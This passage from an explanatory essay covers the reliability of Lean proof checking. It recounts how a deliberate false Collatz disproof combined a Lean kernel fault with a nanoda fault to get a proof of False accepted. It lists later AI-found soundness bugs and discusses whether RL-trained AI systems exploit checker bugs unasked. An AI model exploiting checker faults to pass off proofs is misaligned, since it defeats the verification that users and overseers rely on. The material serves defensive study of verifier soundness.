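| Finding the proof | Posed in 1852, proved in 1976, simplified in 1997 | Hales full-time from January 1994, much of it with Ferguson, until August 1998 |
| Formalizing it | 2000 to 2005, about 50,000 lines | 2003 to 2014, about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines |
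| Checking the formal proof | Gonthier gives no total | About 5,000 processor-hours for the inequalities, about a day for the rest |
| Reading the statement | About 140 lines | About ten lines and the standard definitions they use |

Formalizing the proof took the most work in the Kepler case. Going by the dates, Hales and Ferguson spent under ten person-years finding the proof, and formalizing it took at least twice that. Checking the formal proof took less than a week on 32 processor cores. For someone who receives the finished formal proof, checking it therefore takes far less work than finding the proof did.

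The claim that checking a proof takes less work than finding it fails for someone who receives only the paper and the programs, as the twelve referees of the Kepler proof did. A kernel could check the proof only after someone had formalized it, which took more work than finding it had. In 2014, then, the claim was true only if the producer did the formalizing, though AI systems have since made that step far less work.

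Both cases pass on the capability reading. The kernels have no strategy for finding proofs of this kind, yet checking with them gave a definite result where twelve experts could not reach one. People can also do their part of the checking without being able to do the mathematics. Hales and colleagues say that an audit needs specialist knowledge in only a few places, and that any trained user of the two proof assistants can do the rest. The main exception is comparing the long set of graph definitions in Isabelle with those in HOL Light.

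Formalization has a strong record of catching honest mistakes. It caught a bug in a program and an error in the main text that referees had missed in years of review. The evidence that it stops a producer who wants bad work accepted is much weaker. Adams showed that a hostile script could compromise HOL Light, and the replay ruled this out for the main text but not for the inequalities or the graphs. Gonthier's proof is all in one system, so nobody has to trust a translation, but it depends on a much larger kernel. Nobody in either project submitted false proofs on purpose to see how many would be accepted.

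## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and faults in the checker

In July 2026 somebody deliberately got a proof assistant to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem nearly a century old. The problem concerns a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing had never found an exception.

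On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of False and reported the problem. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix one hour later and released it the same day.

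In Lean, False is a proposition defined to have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of False gives a proof of every other statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. Gopinathan's reduction therefore showed that the repository had nothing to do with the conjecture. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by formal-methods practitioners Max and Thomas, the repository was a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a rival checker that Kumar co-wrote. Kumar was not seriously trying to pass it off as mathematics. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could find the cheat.

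### What each checker failed to check

The fault in Lean's kernel concerned inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A definition is nested if it uses the new type inside another type. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees, which puts "tree" inside "list". For nested definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which here is roughly a special copy of "list" for trees, and works with the copy.

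Some types have a parameter that isn't used to build their members. When the kernel made its copy of such a type, it dropped this parameter, along with whatever expression the author had put there. The kernel never checked that expression, so an author could write nonsense there and use it to derive False.

nanoda did check that expression, but it had an unrelated fault. A projection takes one component out of a structured object, such as the first half of a pair, and nanoda did not verify which type of object the projection named. In the place that Lean's kernel skipped, Kumar's proof had an expression that nanoda would accept because of this second fault. With only the kernel's fault to work with, the proof would have failed in nanoda. With only nanoda's fault, it would have failed in the kernel.

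Adding lean4lean, the checker by Carneiro that rechecked all of Mathlib, would not have helped. Its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the same fault. Carneiro had proved parts of lean4lean correct, but not yet the part that handles inductive types. De Moura thinks somebody would have found the fault when trying to finish that part of the proof.

Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from hostile parties, did not stop the attack either, according to Lean's release notes for July 28. An ordinary Lean file could not have carried out the attack, because the elaborator checks the expression that the kernel skipped. The attack requires a program that builds the declaration and sends it straight to the kernel, so some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker can also write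 Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. Lean is designed to treat the elaborator as untrusted, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations on its own.

It is unclear how anyone came to combine these two faults. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and nanoda's maintainers had fixed it, a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had just become available. Either way, a producer with access to public bug reports doesn't have to find every fault itself.

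### The other soundness bugs of 2026

Three days before Kumar's repository appeared, the developers had patched a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes for July 22 treat it as less serious. It can be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug does not affect anyone who uses comparator.

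After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six more patches. According to Lean's August 10 release notes, three fixed soundness bugs, one a possible soundness bug, and two lesser mistakes. Only one of the six flaws could get a bad proof past comparator, and nanoda caught all of them.

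De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24. The next Lean release, on September 14, closed three more ways to prove False, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. The release notes describe them in some detail.

One fault came from a shortcut in how the kernel compares expressions. If the kernel had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as matching too. The comparison method does not guarantee this, so the result could depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. Another fault was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. In some cases the kernel could not determine this and should have rejected the proof, but it treated the expression as not being a proposition and skipped a safeguard.

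The last was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. The runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory, and use the corruption to prove False. (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a similar fault in Lean's string handling.) In the same release the developers stopped supporting old versions of GMP, an outside library for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in it could also make Lean unsound.

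The following table lists the bugs that matter most to someone who receives a proof from an untrusted source.

| Date of patch | Fault | Does nanoda stop the bad proof? |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | The kernel left part of a nested type unchecked | Yes, but the version from a week earlier accepted Kumar's proof |
| August 10 | The kernel did not recognize that some types may turn out to be propositions | Yes |
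| September 14 | The result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Yes |
| September 14 | The kernel answered "not a proposition" when it could not tell | No, it accepted the same bad proof |
| September 14 | A memory counter overflowed | Yes, because it does not use Lean's runtime |

The test for propositions is the most worrying row because two programmers working in different languages made the same mistake, so an attacker needed only one trick to get past both the kernel and nanoda. The developers believe lean4lean does not have this fault. The July fault was in the kernel and lean4lean, but not in nanoda.

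Until then the record had looked excellent. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, in its entire release history. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) likewise recalls many years with very few such bugs in Lean, then a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Other proof assistants had a spike too. Lean 4 has a new kernel, so the two records are not strictly comparable. Still, the earlier lack of reports seems partly due to how little people had searched for bugs.

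### When a second checker multiplies reliability

The probability that two checkers both accept a bad proof is

P(kernel accepts) × P(second checker accepts, given that the kernel does).

The value of the second checker depends entirely on the second factor. Suppose honest authors submit a million faulty proofs, and each checker wrongly accepts one in 10,000. The kernel then accepts 100. If the checkers' faults are independent, the second checker has a one in 10,000 chance of accepting each of those, so an average of 0.01 faulty proofs will pass both.

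But suppose that ten of the 100 get through because of a mistake that both programmers made. Those ten pass both checkers, so the second checker reduces the number of errors by a factor of 10 instead of 10,000. If the second programmer ported the relevant code from the kernel, the second checker catches none of the 100.

These figures hold only if faulty proofs arrive at random. A producer that wants a bad proof accepted can download the same checkers, test its attempts in private, and submit only what passes. The risk then depends mainly on how long it takes to find a bad proof that passes, rather than on how rare such proofs are.

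Suppose the producer searches all the checkers at the same time, has a 10% chance each week of finding a usable fault in any given checker, and can always combine the faults it finds in a single proof. Its chance of success within 26 weeks then depends on how quickly the developers fix faults.

| | One checker | Two checkers | Five checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults stay open | 94% | 87% | 72% |
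| Developers close each fault within a week | 94% | 23% | 0.03% |

If faults stay unfixed, the producer can collect them one at a time, and four extra checkers make little difference. If the developers fix each fault within a week, the producer has to find one in every checker during the same week, so the probabilities multiply again and extra checkers help a great deal. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the age of Kumar's copy of nanoda mattered, since the current version would have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that people who rely on a second checker need up-to-date versions of both. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default and follows its updates daily.

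An attacker can combine faults in two checkers only when one fault leaves room for the other. The kernel's missing check did this by letting the author put anything in the unchecked place. A fault that both checkers share is worse, because the attacker doesn't need a second one.

Having many checkers also helps people find faults. Lean's developers run a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, to which anyone can submit a checker. By Breitner's count, it had 36 checkers in December 2026. In slides from June, the developers argue that disagreements between two independent kernels about a proof expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Comparing kernels can't reveal a mistake they all share, however, because it produces no disagreement.

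### Paulson's spare car

Paulson, who has defended the LCF design for decades, drew a harsher lesson. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares storing proofs, as Lean does and LCF systems do not, to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. Stored proofs use a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, both the kernel and the independent check failed.

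Paulson also argues that storing proofs caused the fault. Systems that store proofs seem to build complicated features such as nested inductive types into the kernel, where a mistake can lead to a contradiction. HOL Light and Isabelle start from a few axioms and derive inductive types and recursive functions as ordinary theorems. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation can't make the kernel accept something false. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends that anyone who cares most about soundness use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that Kumar co-wrote.

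The complaint about the kernel's contents is persuasive, and Breitner's later work is consistent with it. In August he released lean-inductive-models, a tool that rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves as it should. The tool catches the attacks that an OpenAI agent built on the faulty comparisons. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic that the kernel must implement.

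The spare car comparison now looks less convincing. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every kernel mistake that OpenAI's search had found by then, so anyone running nanoda would have been safe from them. Because these mistakes were found by a deliberate search, they are not quite the kind of case Paulson asked for, in which a second checker flags a proof already in circulation.

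De Moura's main argument for proof objects is that the kernel can check a finished proof in its own process, separate from the program that produced it. An ordinary LCF system runs the author's script in the same process as the kernel, a weakness that Adams demonstrated with an altered Flyspeck script. For a proof from an untrusted AI system, the separation seems worth the extra memory that proof objects use.

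### Do AI systems exploit these bugs unasked?

Kumar intended the false proof to pass. Another worry is that an AI system asked to prove a theorem might instead look for a fault in the checker because that is easier. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, "will exploit every shortcut", and he therefore treats the soundness of the kernel as part of AI safety.

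In December 2026 Breitner called the concern theoretical. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which somebody made an agent look sneaky.

Max is less sure, and points out in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately or discovered some when a model cheated during training. Lean's release notes attribute the discovery of the three September bugs to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests that those, at least, were found by a deliberate search.

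These accounts conflict less than they seem to. De Moura makes a prediction about systems under pressure to score well, while Breitner reports what he has seen. Breitner is well placed to hear about public cases, but AI companies do much of their training in private. His testimony is good evidence that such cheating is not common in published Lean proofs, but weaker evidence about what happens during training.

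Max and Thomas have bet $256 on a related question. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and finding the flaw still takes at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong formal statement. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to cheat, but he is betting that people will notice quickly. An exported proof is an inert file that investigators can inspect in many ways, and exploits tend to break under unusual tests. For example, writing Kumar's bad declaration out as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. Thomas worries most about a small exploit hidden among millions of lines of generated code.

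### Checkers that come with a proof

Testing can find faults in a checker but cannot prove that it has none, so Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. On July 30, he and Claude began a first attempt, a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he gave it up because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. He then turned to con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a single proof that covers every statement it can accept. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

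The proof shows that every collection of declarations con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type. The proposition False corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set, which has none. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm and also shows that Lean's logic is consistent, provided that the set theory is.

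The model follows earlier work by Carneiro, which uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with the assumption that for every number n there are n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC can't prove that any exist. The model needs them because Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, each containing the one before. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reassures mathematicians by citing a 1997 result by B. Werner, who translated ZFC into a type theory like Lean's and translated a version of that theory back into set theory. Only the translation back needs inaccessible cardinals. Few mathematicians expect the assumption that they exist to fail.

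The proof doesn't make checking slower. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

A correct algorithm can still give a wrong answer if the compiler or runtime has a fault, as the overflowing counter showed. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used a verification tool named Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The second checker is useful because it uses a different compiler and runtime, which the proof doesn't cover. A bad proof that exploits a fault in one of these is therefore unlikely to pass both programs.

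Lean now includes the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a proof and runs all five on it inside a sandbox. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

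The trusted base still includes the compilers, the runtimes, the code for large-number arithmetic, the operating system and the processor, none of which has such a proof. Max mentions Rowhammer, an attack that uses the physics of memory chips, as a reason for humility about hardware. The set theory also has to be consistent, and somebody has to confirm that the theorem about con-leche means what its users think it means, which is Pollack's second question applied to the checker.

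The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a fault in the kernel could have let through a bad proof about con-leche. This is not a large worry, because the summer's soundness bugs needed deliberately constructed input, and anyone with doubts can check the proof with nanoda.

### Reliability against a hostile producer

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes two extreme reactions to all this. Some people think a paper with Lean code must be correct, while others think we learn little from a checker with soundness bugs, especially when AI systems try to game it. Both groups overlook who produced the proof.

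Machine checking still looks reliable when authors are honest. The bugs that could let a bad proof past comparator required input that nobody would write by accident, so they give little reason to doubt the theorems mathematicians have checked over the years.

The reliability reading was false in July 2026 when the producer wanted bad work accepted. The official kernel accepted a proof of False despite its small size and clean record, comparator did not prevent it, and a slightly old independent checker accepted the proof too. The reading is much closer to true for someone who runs con-leche and con-ron on an exported proof, because an attacker now has to find a fault in the machinery that both depend on.

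Lean's users can also recover from a wrong result. Once the checker is patched, anyone can rerun it on every stored proof that the faulty version accepted, and withdraw the ones that fail.

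## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis in millions of lines of Lean

Between August and November 2026, while Lean's developers were still dealing with the summer's soundness bugs, Claude wrote Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. No person has read either proof in full. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude formalized an argument that mathematicians had accepted for thirty years. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so Claude and a human mathematician also had to find the argument. Both statements are short and familiar, so people could judge them quickly and leave the proofs to the checkers.

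### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it contained an error, which he repaired with Richard Taylor. The version published in 1995 had 129 pages and took months to verify, according to David Bailey (2026) in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

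The proof works by contradiction. Every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so ruling out solutions for those exponents is enough. A solution of aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would give an elliptic curve, a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. Wiles's theorem implies that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with an unusual amount of symmetry. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a much simpler kind of modular form exists, but there are none of that kind. Claude's version of the argument covers primes from 17 upward, and an earlier Lean proof by another team covers the smaller ones.

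According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team started the Claude agents on August 7 on Prove2Me, a platform that divides a proof into "cards". Each card holds one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof, which may cite the statements on other cards. The agents worked in parallel to write the statements, check one another's, and prove them. People occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line goal. An earlier attempt had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

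The last card closed on August 17. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and is about 13 million lines long. Mathlib, which hundreds of people built over many years, has about 2.5 million lines.

The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one agent found that it had approved a false lemma after settling a case by argument when it should have computed it. Mistakes like this waste time but cannot damage the result, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false lemma. A strange definition in the middle of the proof doesn't matter to the reader either, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers.

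The platform marked a card "Proved" after checking its proof separately, taking the statements it cited for granted. Two cards that cited each other could therefore both pass without either being proved. Claude told the team that the honest description that night was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled every card outside the platform. A day later it built the whole proof as a single Lean project, set up to fail if the theorem used a `sorry` or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator and nanoda then accepted the released files.

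Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who writes the Xena blog, leads a five-year project to formalize a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When Anthropic asked him to look at the code, he tried to compile it in a sandbox and ran out of memory. He recounts telling the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, he writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, but Comparator accepted it.

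Buzzard also looked for cheating. He asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left about 100 lines for him to inspect. According to The Next Web, those lines only defined a convenience tactic.

### What Alpöge released

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with the proof in Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

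Alpöge did not publish a paper. The note put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, too long and unreadable to post. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge called that number a joke three days later, and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Even at that length, a referee who read 20 pages a day would need more than eight years to finish.

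The note indicates that the idea came from Sergei Stepanov's twentieth-century method for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which one counts the points on a curve over a finite number system. The method uses a nonzero polynomial that vanishes several times at every point. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, then N is at most D/m. For a given D, a larger m gives a stronger bound.

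Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times. Alpöge says Claude suggested imitating this with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of the resulting argument.

### One line in Mathlib

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

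ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is exactly one smooth way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The places where it equals zero determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann's conjecture was that every other zero has real part 1/2.

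Mathlib already contained this statement, as Sutherland (2026) shows in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. With the usual mathematical signs in place of Lean's notation, it reads:

```
∀s ∈ ℂ.
  ζ(s) = 0  ∧  ¬(∃n ∈ ℕ. s = −2(n + 1))  ∧  s ≠ 1
  →  Re(s) = 1/2
```

- `∀s ∈ ℂ` means "for every complex number s". The three conditions on the next line restrict which s the claim covers.
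- `ζ(s) = 0` is the condition that s is a zero. Mathlib's name for the function is `riemannZeta`.
- `¬(∃n ∈ ℕ. s = −2(n + 1))` excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value. As in HOL Light, a function must return something everywhere, so `riemannZeta 1` is some number. If that number happened to be 0, the statement would be false for a reason that has nothing to do with Riemann.
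- `Re(s) = 1/2` is the conclusion. The real part of s is a real number, so Lean reads `1/2` as one half. Between natural numbers, Lean would round the same expression down to 0.

Even a short formal statement can get a detail wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

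The remaining risk is in the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is longer and more technical. A reader doesn't have to study it, however, because Mathlib includes proofs that the function agrees with the sum above when the real part of s exceeds 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only one function has both properties.

There is another check on the statement. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which bounds the sum σ(n) of the divisors of n:

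σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n for every n above 5040,

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. By Maier's account, combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization yields this inequality, and comparator accepted the combined result. If Mathlib's statement had been too weak, this derivation would probably have failed. Anyone who distrusts `riemannZeta` can read Robin's inequality instead, which doesn't mention complex numbers at all.

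The archive also proves a generalized hypothesis, though a narrower one than the name often suggests. A Dirichlet L-function is a variant of the zeta function that multiplies the terms by a repeating pattern of weights. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

which helps to count the primes that leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The archive has four further theorems, including the analogous claim for every Dirichlet L-function. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families too, such as the L-functions of elliptic curves, and the archive doesn't cover those.

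### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Volunteers answered all four for Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of November 21 from the Lean and Mathlib communities.

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? It is Mathlib's own definition, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before anyone had a proof.
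2. Does the code compile? Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the first day. By the next day dozens of people had done the same.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two separately written programs, comparator and a new mode of con-leche, compared the statements and found that they match.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. They included con-leche and con-ron, whose checking algorithm comes with its own proof of soundness.

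The sources differ slightly on when the fourth result came in. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the whole exported proof, but Maier reports that runs of the official kernel on this export were still going the following morning. Different people may have been at different stages. The discrepancy hardly matters, because Sutherland used the official kernel to recheck every file individually on November 20, and all of them passed.

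### Comparing the statements

Answering the third question requires a program because a name doesn't show how something is defined. Alpöge's main file ends with a theorem `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. That line would look the same if a dishonest author had hidden a different definition of `RiemannHypothesis`, or of the zeta function, somewhere in the 175,187 files.

To rule this out, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems with `sorry` in place of the proofs. The comparison tool checks that each theorem in the challenge has the same statement as the theorem of that name in Alpöge's proof. It also compares the definitions of the terms in those statements, such as `RiemannHypothesis`, then the terms in those definitions, such as `riemannZeta`, until it has covered everything the statements depend on. If Alpöge had redefined `riemannZeta`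 as a function that is never zero, the theorem would have been trivial to prove, but the comparison would have failed.

The challenge came to 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 for the whole proof. So the one-line statement depends on a great deal of Mathlib, and people could judge it in a day only because Mathlib's reviewers had already read that material over several years.

The tools worked on an export, a data file of 62 gigabytes when unpacked, because checking it doesn't run any of Alpöge's code. Somebody has to compile the source once to create the export. But if a sound checker accepts the file, it contains a valid proof, even if hostile code wrote it.

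Dozens of builds, including one in a sandbox without network access, produced the same export. This confirms that the published source produces the file the checkers accepted.

### How the two proofs do on cost, capability and reliability

Checking took little computation by comparison with earlier projects. These are the published times for some of the main runs:

| Proof | Check | Time | Hardware |
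|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | Clean build from source | 5 h 52 min | 96 cores, 512 GiB of memory |
| Riemann | nanoda on the export | 27 min 42 s | 80 threads |
| Riemann | con-leche on the export | 3 min 15 s | 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory |

The con-leche run used about three and a half hours of processor time. The inequalities in the Kepler proof needed about 5,000 hours.

Both proofs were much easier to check than to produce. Claude generated about six billion tokens of output for the Fermat proof. The Next Web calculates that this would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, though Anthropic will have paid less for its own model. Renting a large machine for the six-hour build that checks the proof costs perhaps tens of dollars. Nobody has published a cost figure for the Riemann proof, but Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks of work with Claude, and the human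 part of judging the proof was mostly reading one line. The checks need more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

These totals leave out the work of writing the checkers and building Mathlib. That seems fair, since both serve every other Lean proof too, but researchers in a field without such tools should not expect the same ratio.

The capability reading fits this case even better than it fit the Kepler conjecture. None of the checkers can do number theory, and the volunteers who ran them had not been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Judging a proof by reading it is very different. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months.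 About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

Reliability is harder to judge, because neither case was a test with deliberately bad proofs. The Fermat case provides weaker evidence because mathematicians were already confident that the theorem was true, so a cheat would have led them to accept a bad proof but not a false theorem. They lacked that assurance for the Riemann hypothesis, so a cheat there could have led them to accept a false result.

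One reason for caution is that Claude helped both find the Riemann proof and check it. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of con-leche's soundness, and both Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used Claude Code to run their checks. Claude could have misreported a result at any of these steps. But the official kernel and nanoda are older programs that Claude did not write, and Sutherland published the export with a few commands that let anybody repeat the run. Many people have rebuilt the proof themselves, and all of them would have had to miss a false report.

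The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time didn't support one of the types in the proof, so they correctly declined to give a verdict, and Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. One of September's soundness bugs arose because the official kernel guessed in a similar situation.

Further evidence came on November 25, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that comparator and six kernels accepted it after five hours. An exploit would have been hard to find among 17 million lines of generated code, and the shorter proof has far less room for one. Sutherland thinks the chance that anything is "fishy" is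 about zero, and on this evidence that seems right.

### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

A small example shows what a certificate leaves out. The first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The proof checks that 1 = 1² and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A kernel would accept that at once. The same step can be drawn with dots, where adding an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots along two sides of an n-by-n square makes the next larger square. The algebra is the same, but the picture shows where the odd numbers come from and suggests asking how many dots the next layer of a cube needs.

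For some purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and where Alpöge's theorems cover the assumption, those results now hold without it. But someone who wants to extend the method to other L-functions has to understand the proof well enough to know which steps depend on special features of the Dirichlet case.

Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from November 20 by how "digested" they were, starting with the most digested. The first, on fluid flow, had a proof that people can read. The second had a readable but rough paper, and the third, the Riemann proof, existed only in Lean. Tao expected it to take some time to digest but saw an advantage in having a human author to ask.

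Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. He also expected mathematicians to remain unsatisfied until somebody distilled the ideas, which he thought would take years. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, was less impressed. Two days after the announcement, he pointed out that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof about how to do mathematics. That was fair, but hardly anyone had had time to look at the argument, so the lack of lessons is little evidence about what it contains.

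Mathematicians understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude formalized it. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct, and he writes in Xena that mathematically the formalization "tells us essentially nothing". Part of his own project is to build a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will do this. Claude described its own proof as "not readable as mathematics". About a fifth of the lines in its proof files are copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

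Work on explaining the Riemann proof began at once. Sernau's team posted a longer edition of its rewrite, about 300,000 lines, meant for reading. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of classical number theory with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its second draft, from November 22, has 265 pages and covers only the original hypothesis about the zeta function. The draft derives the hypothesis from an inequality about sums over prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it proves in full.

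## OpenAI's 2026 proofs and the match between paper and code

Alpöge released code without a paper. OpenAI usually publishes both a paper for people to read and Lean code for a computer to check. Lean's kernel checks only the code, which can differ from the paper, so a successful check doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean theorems

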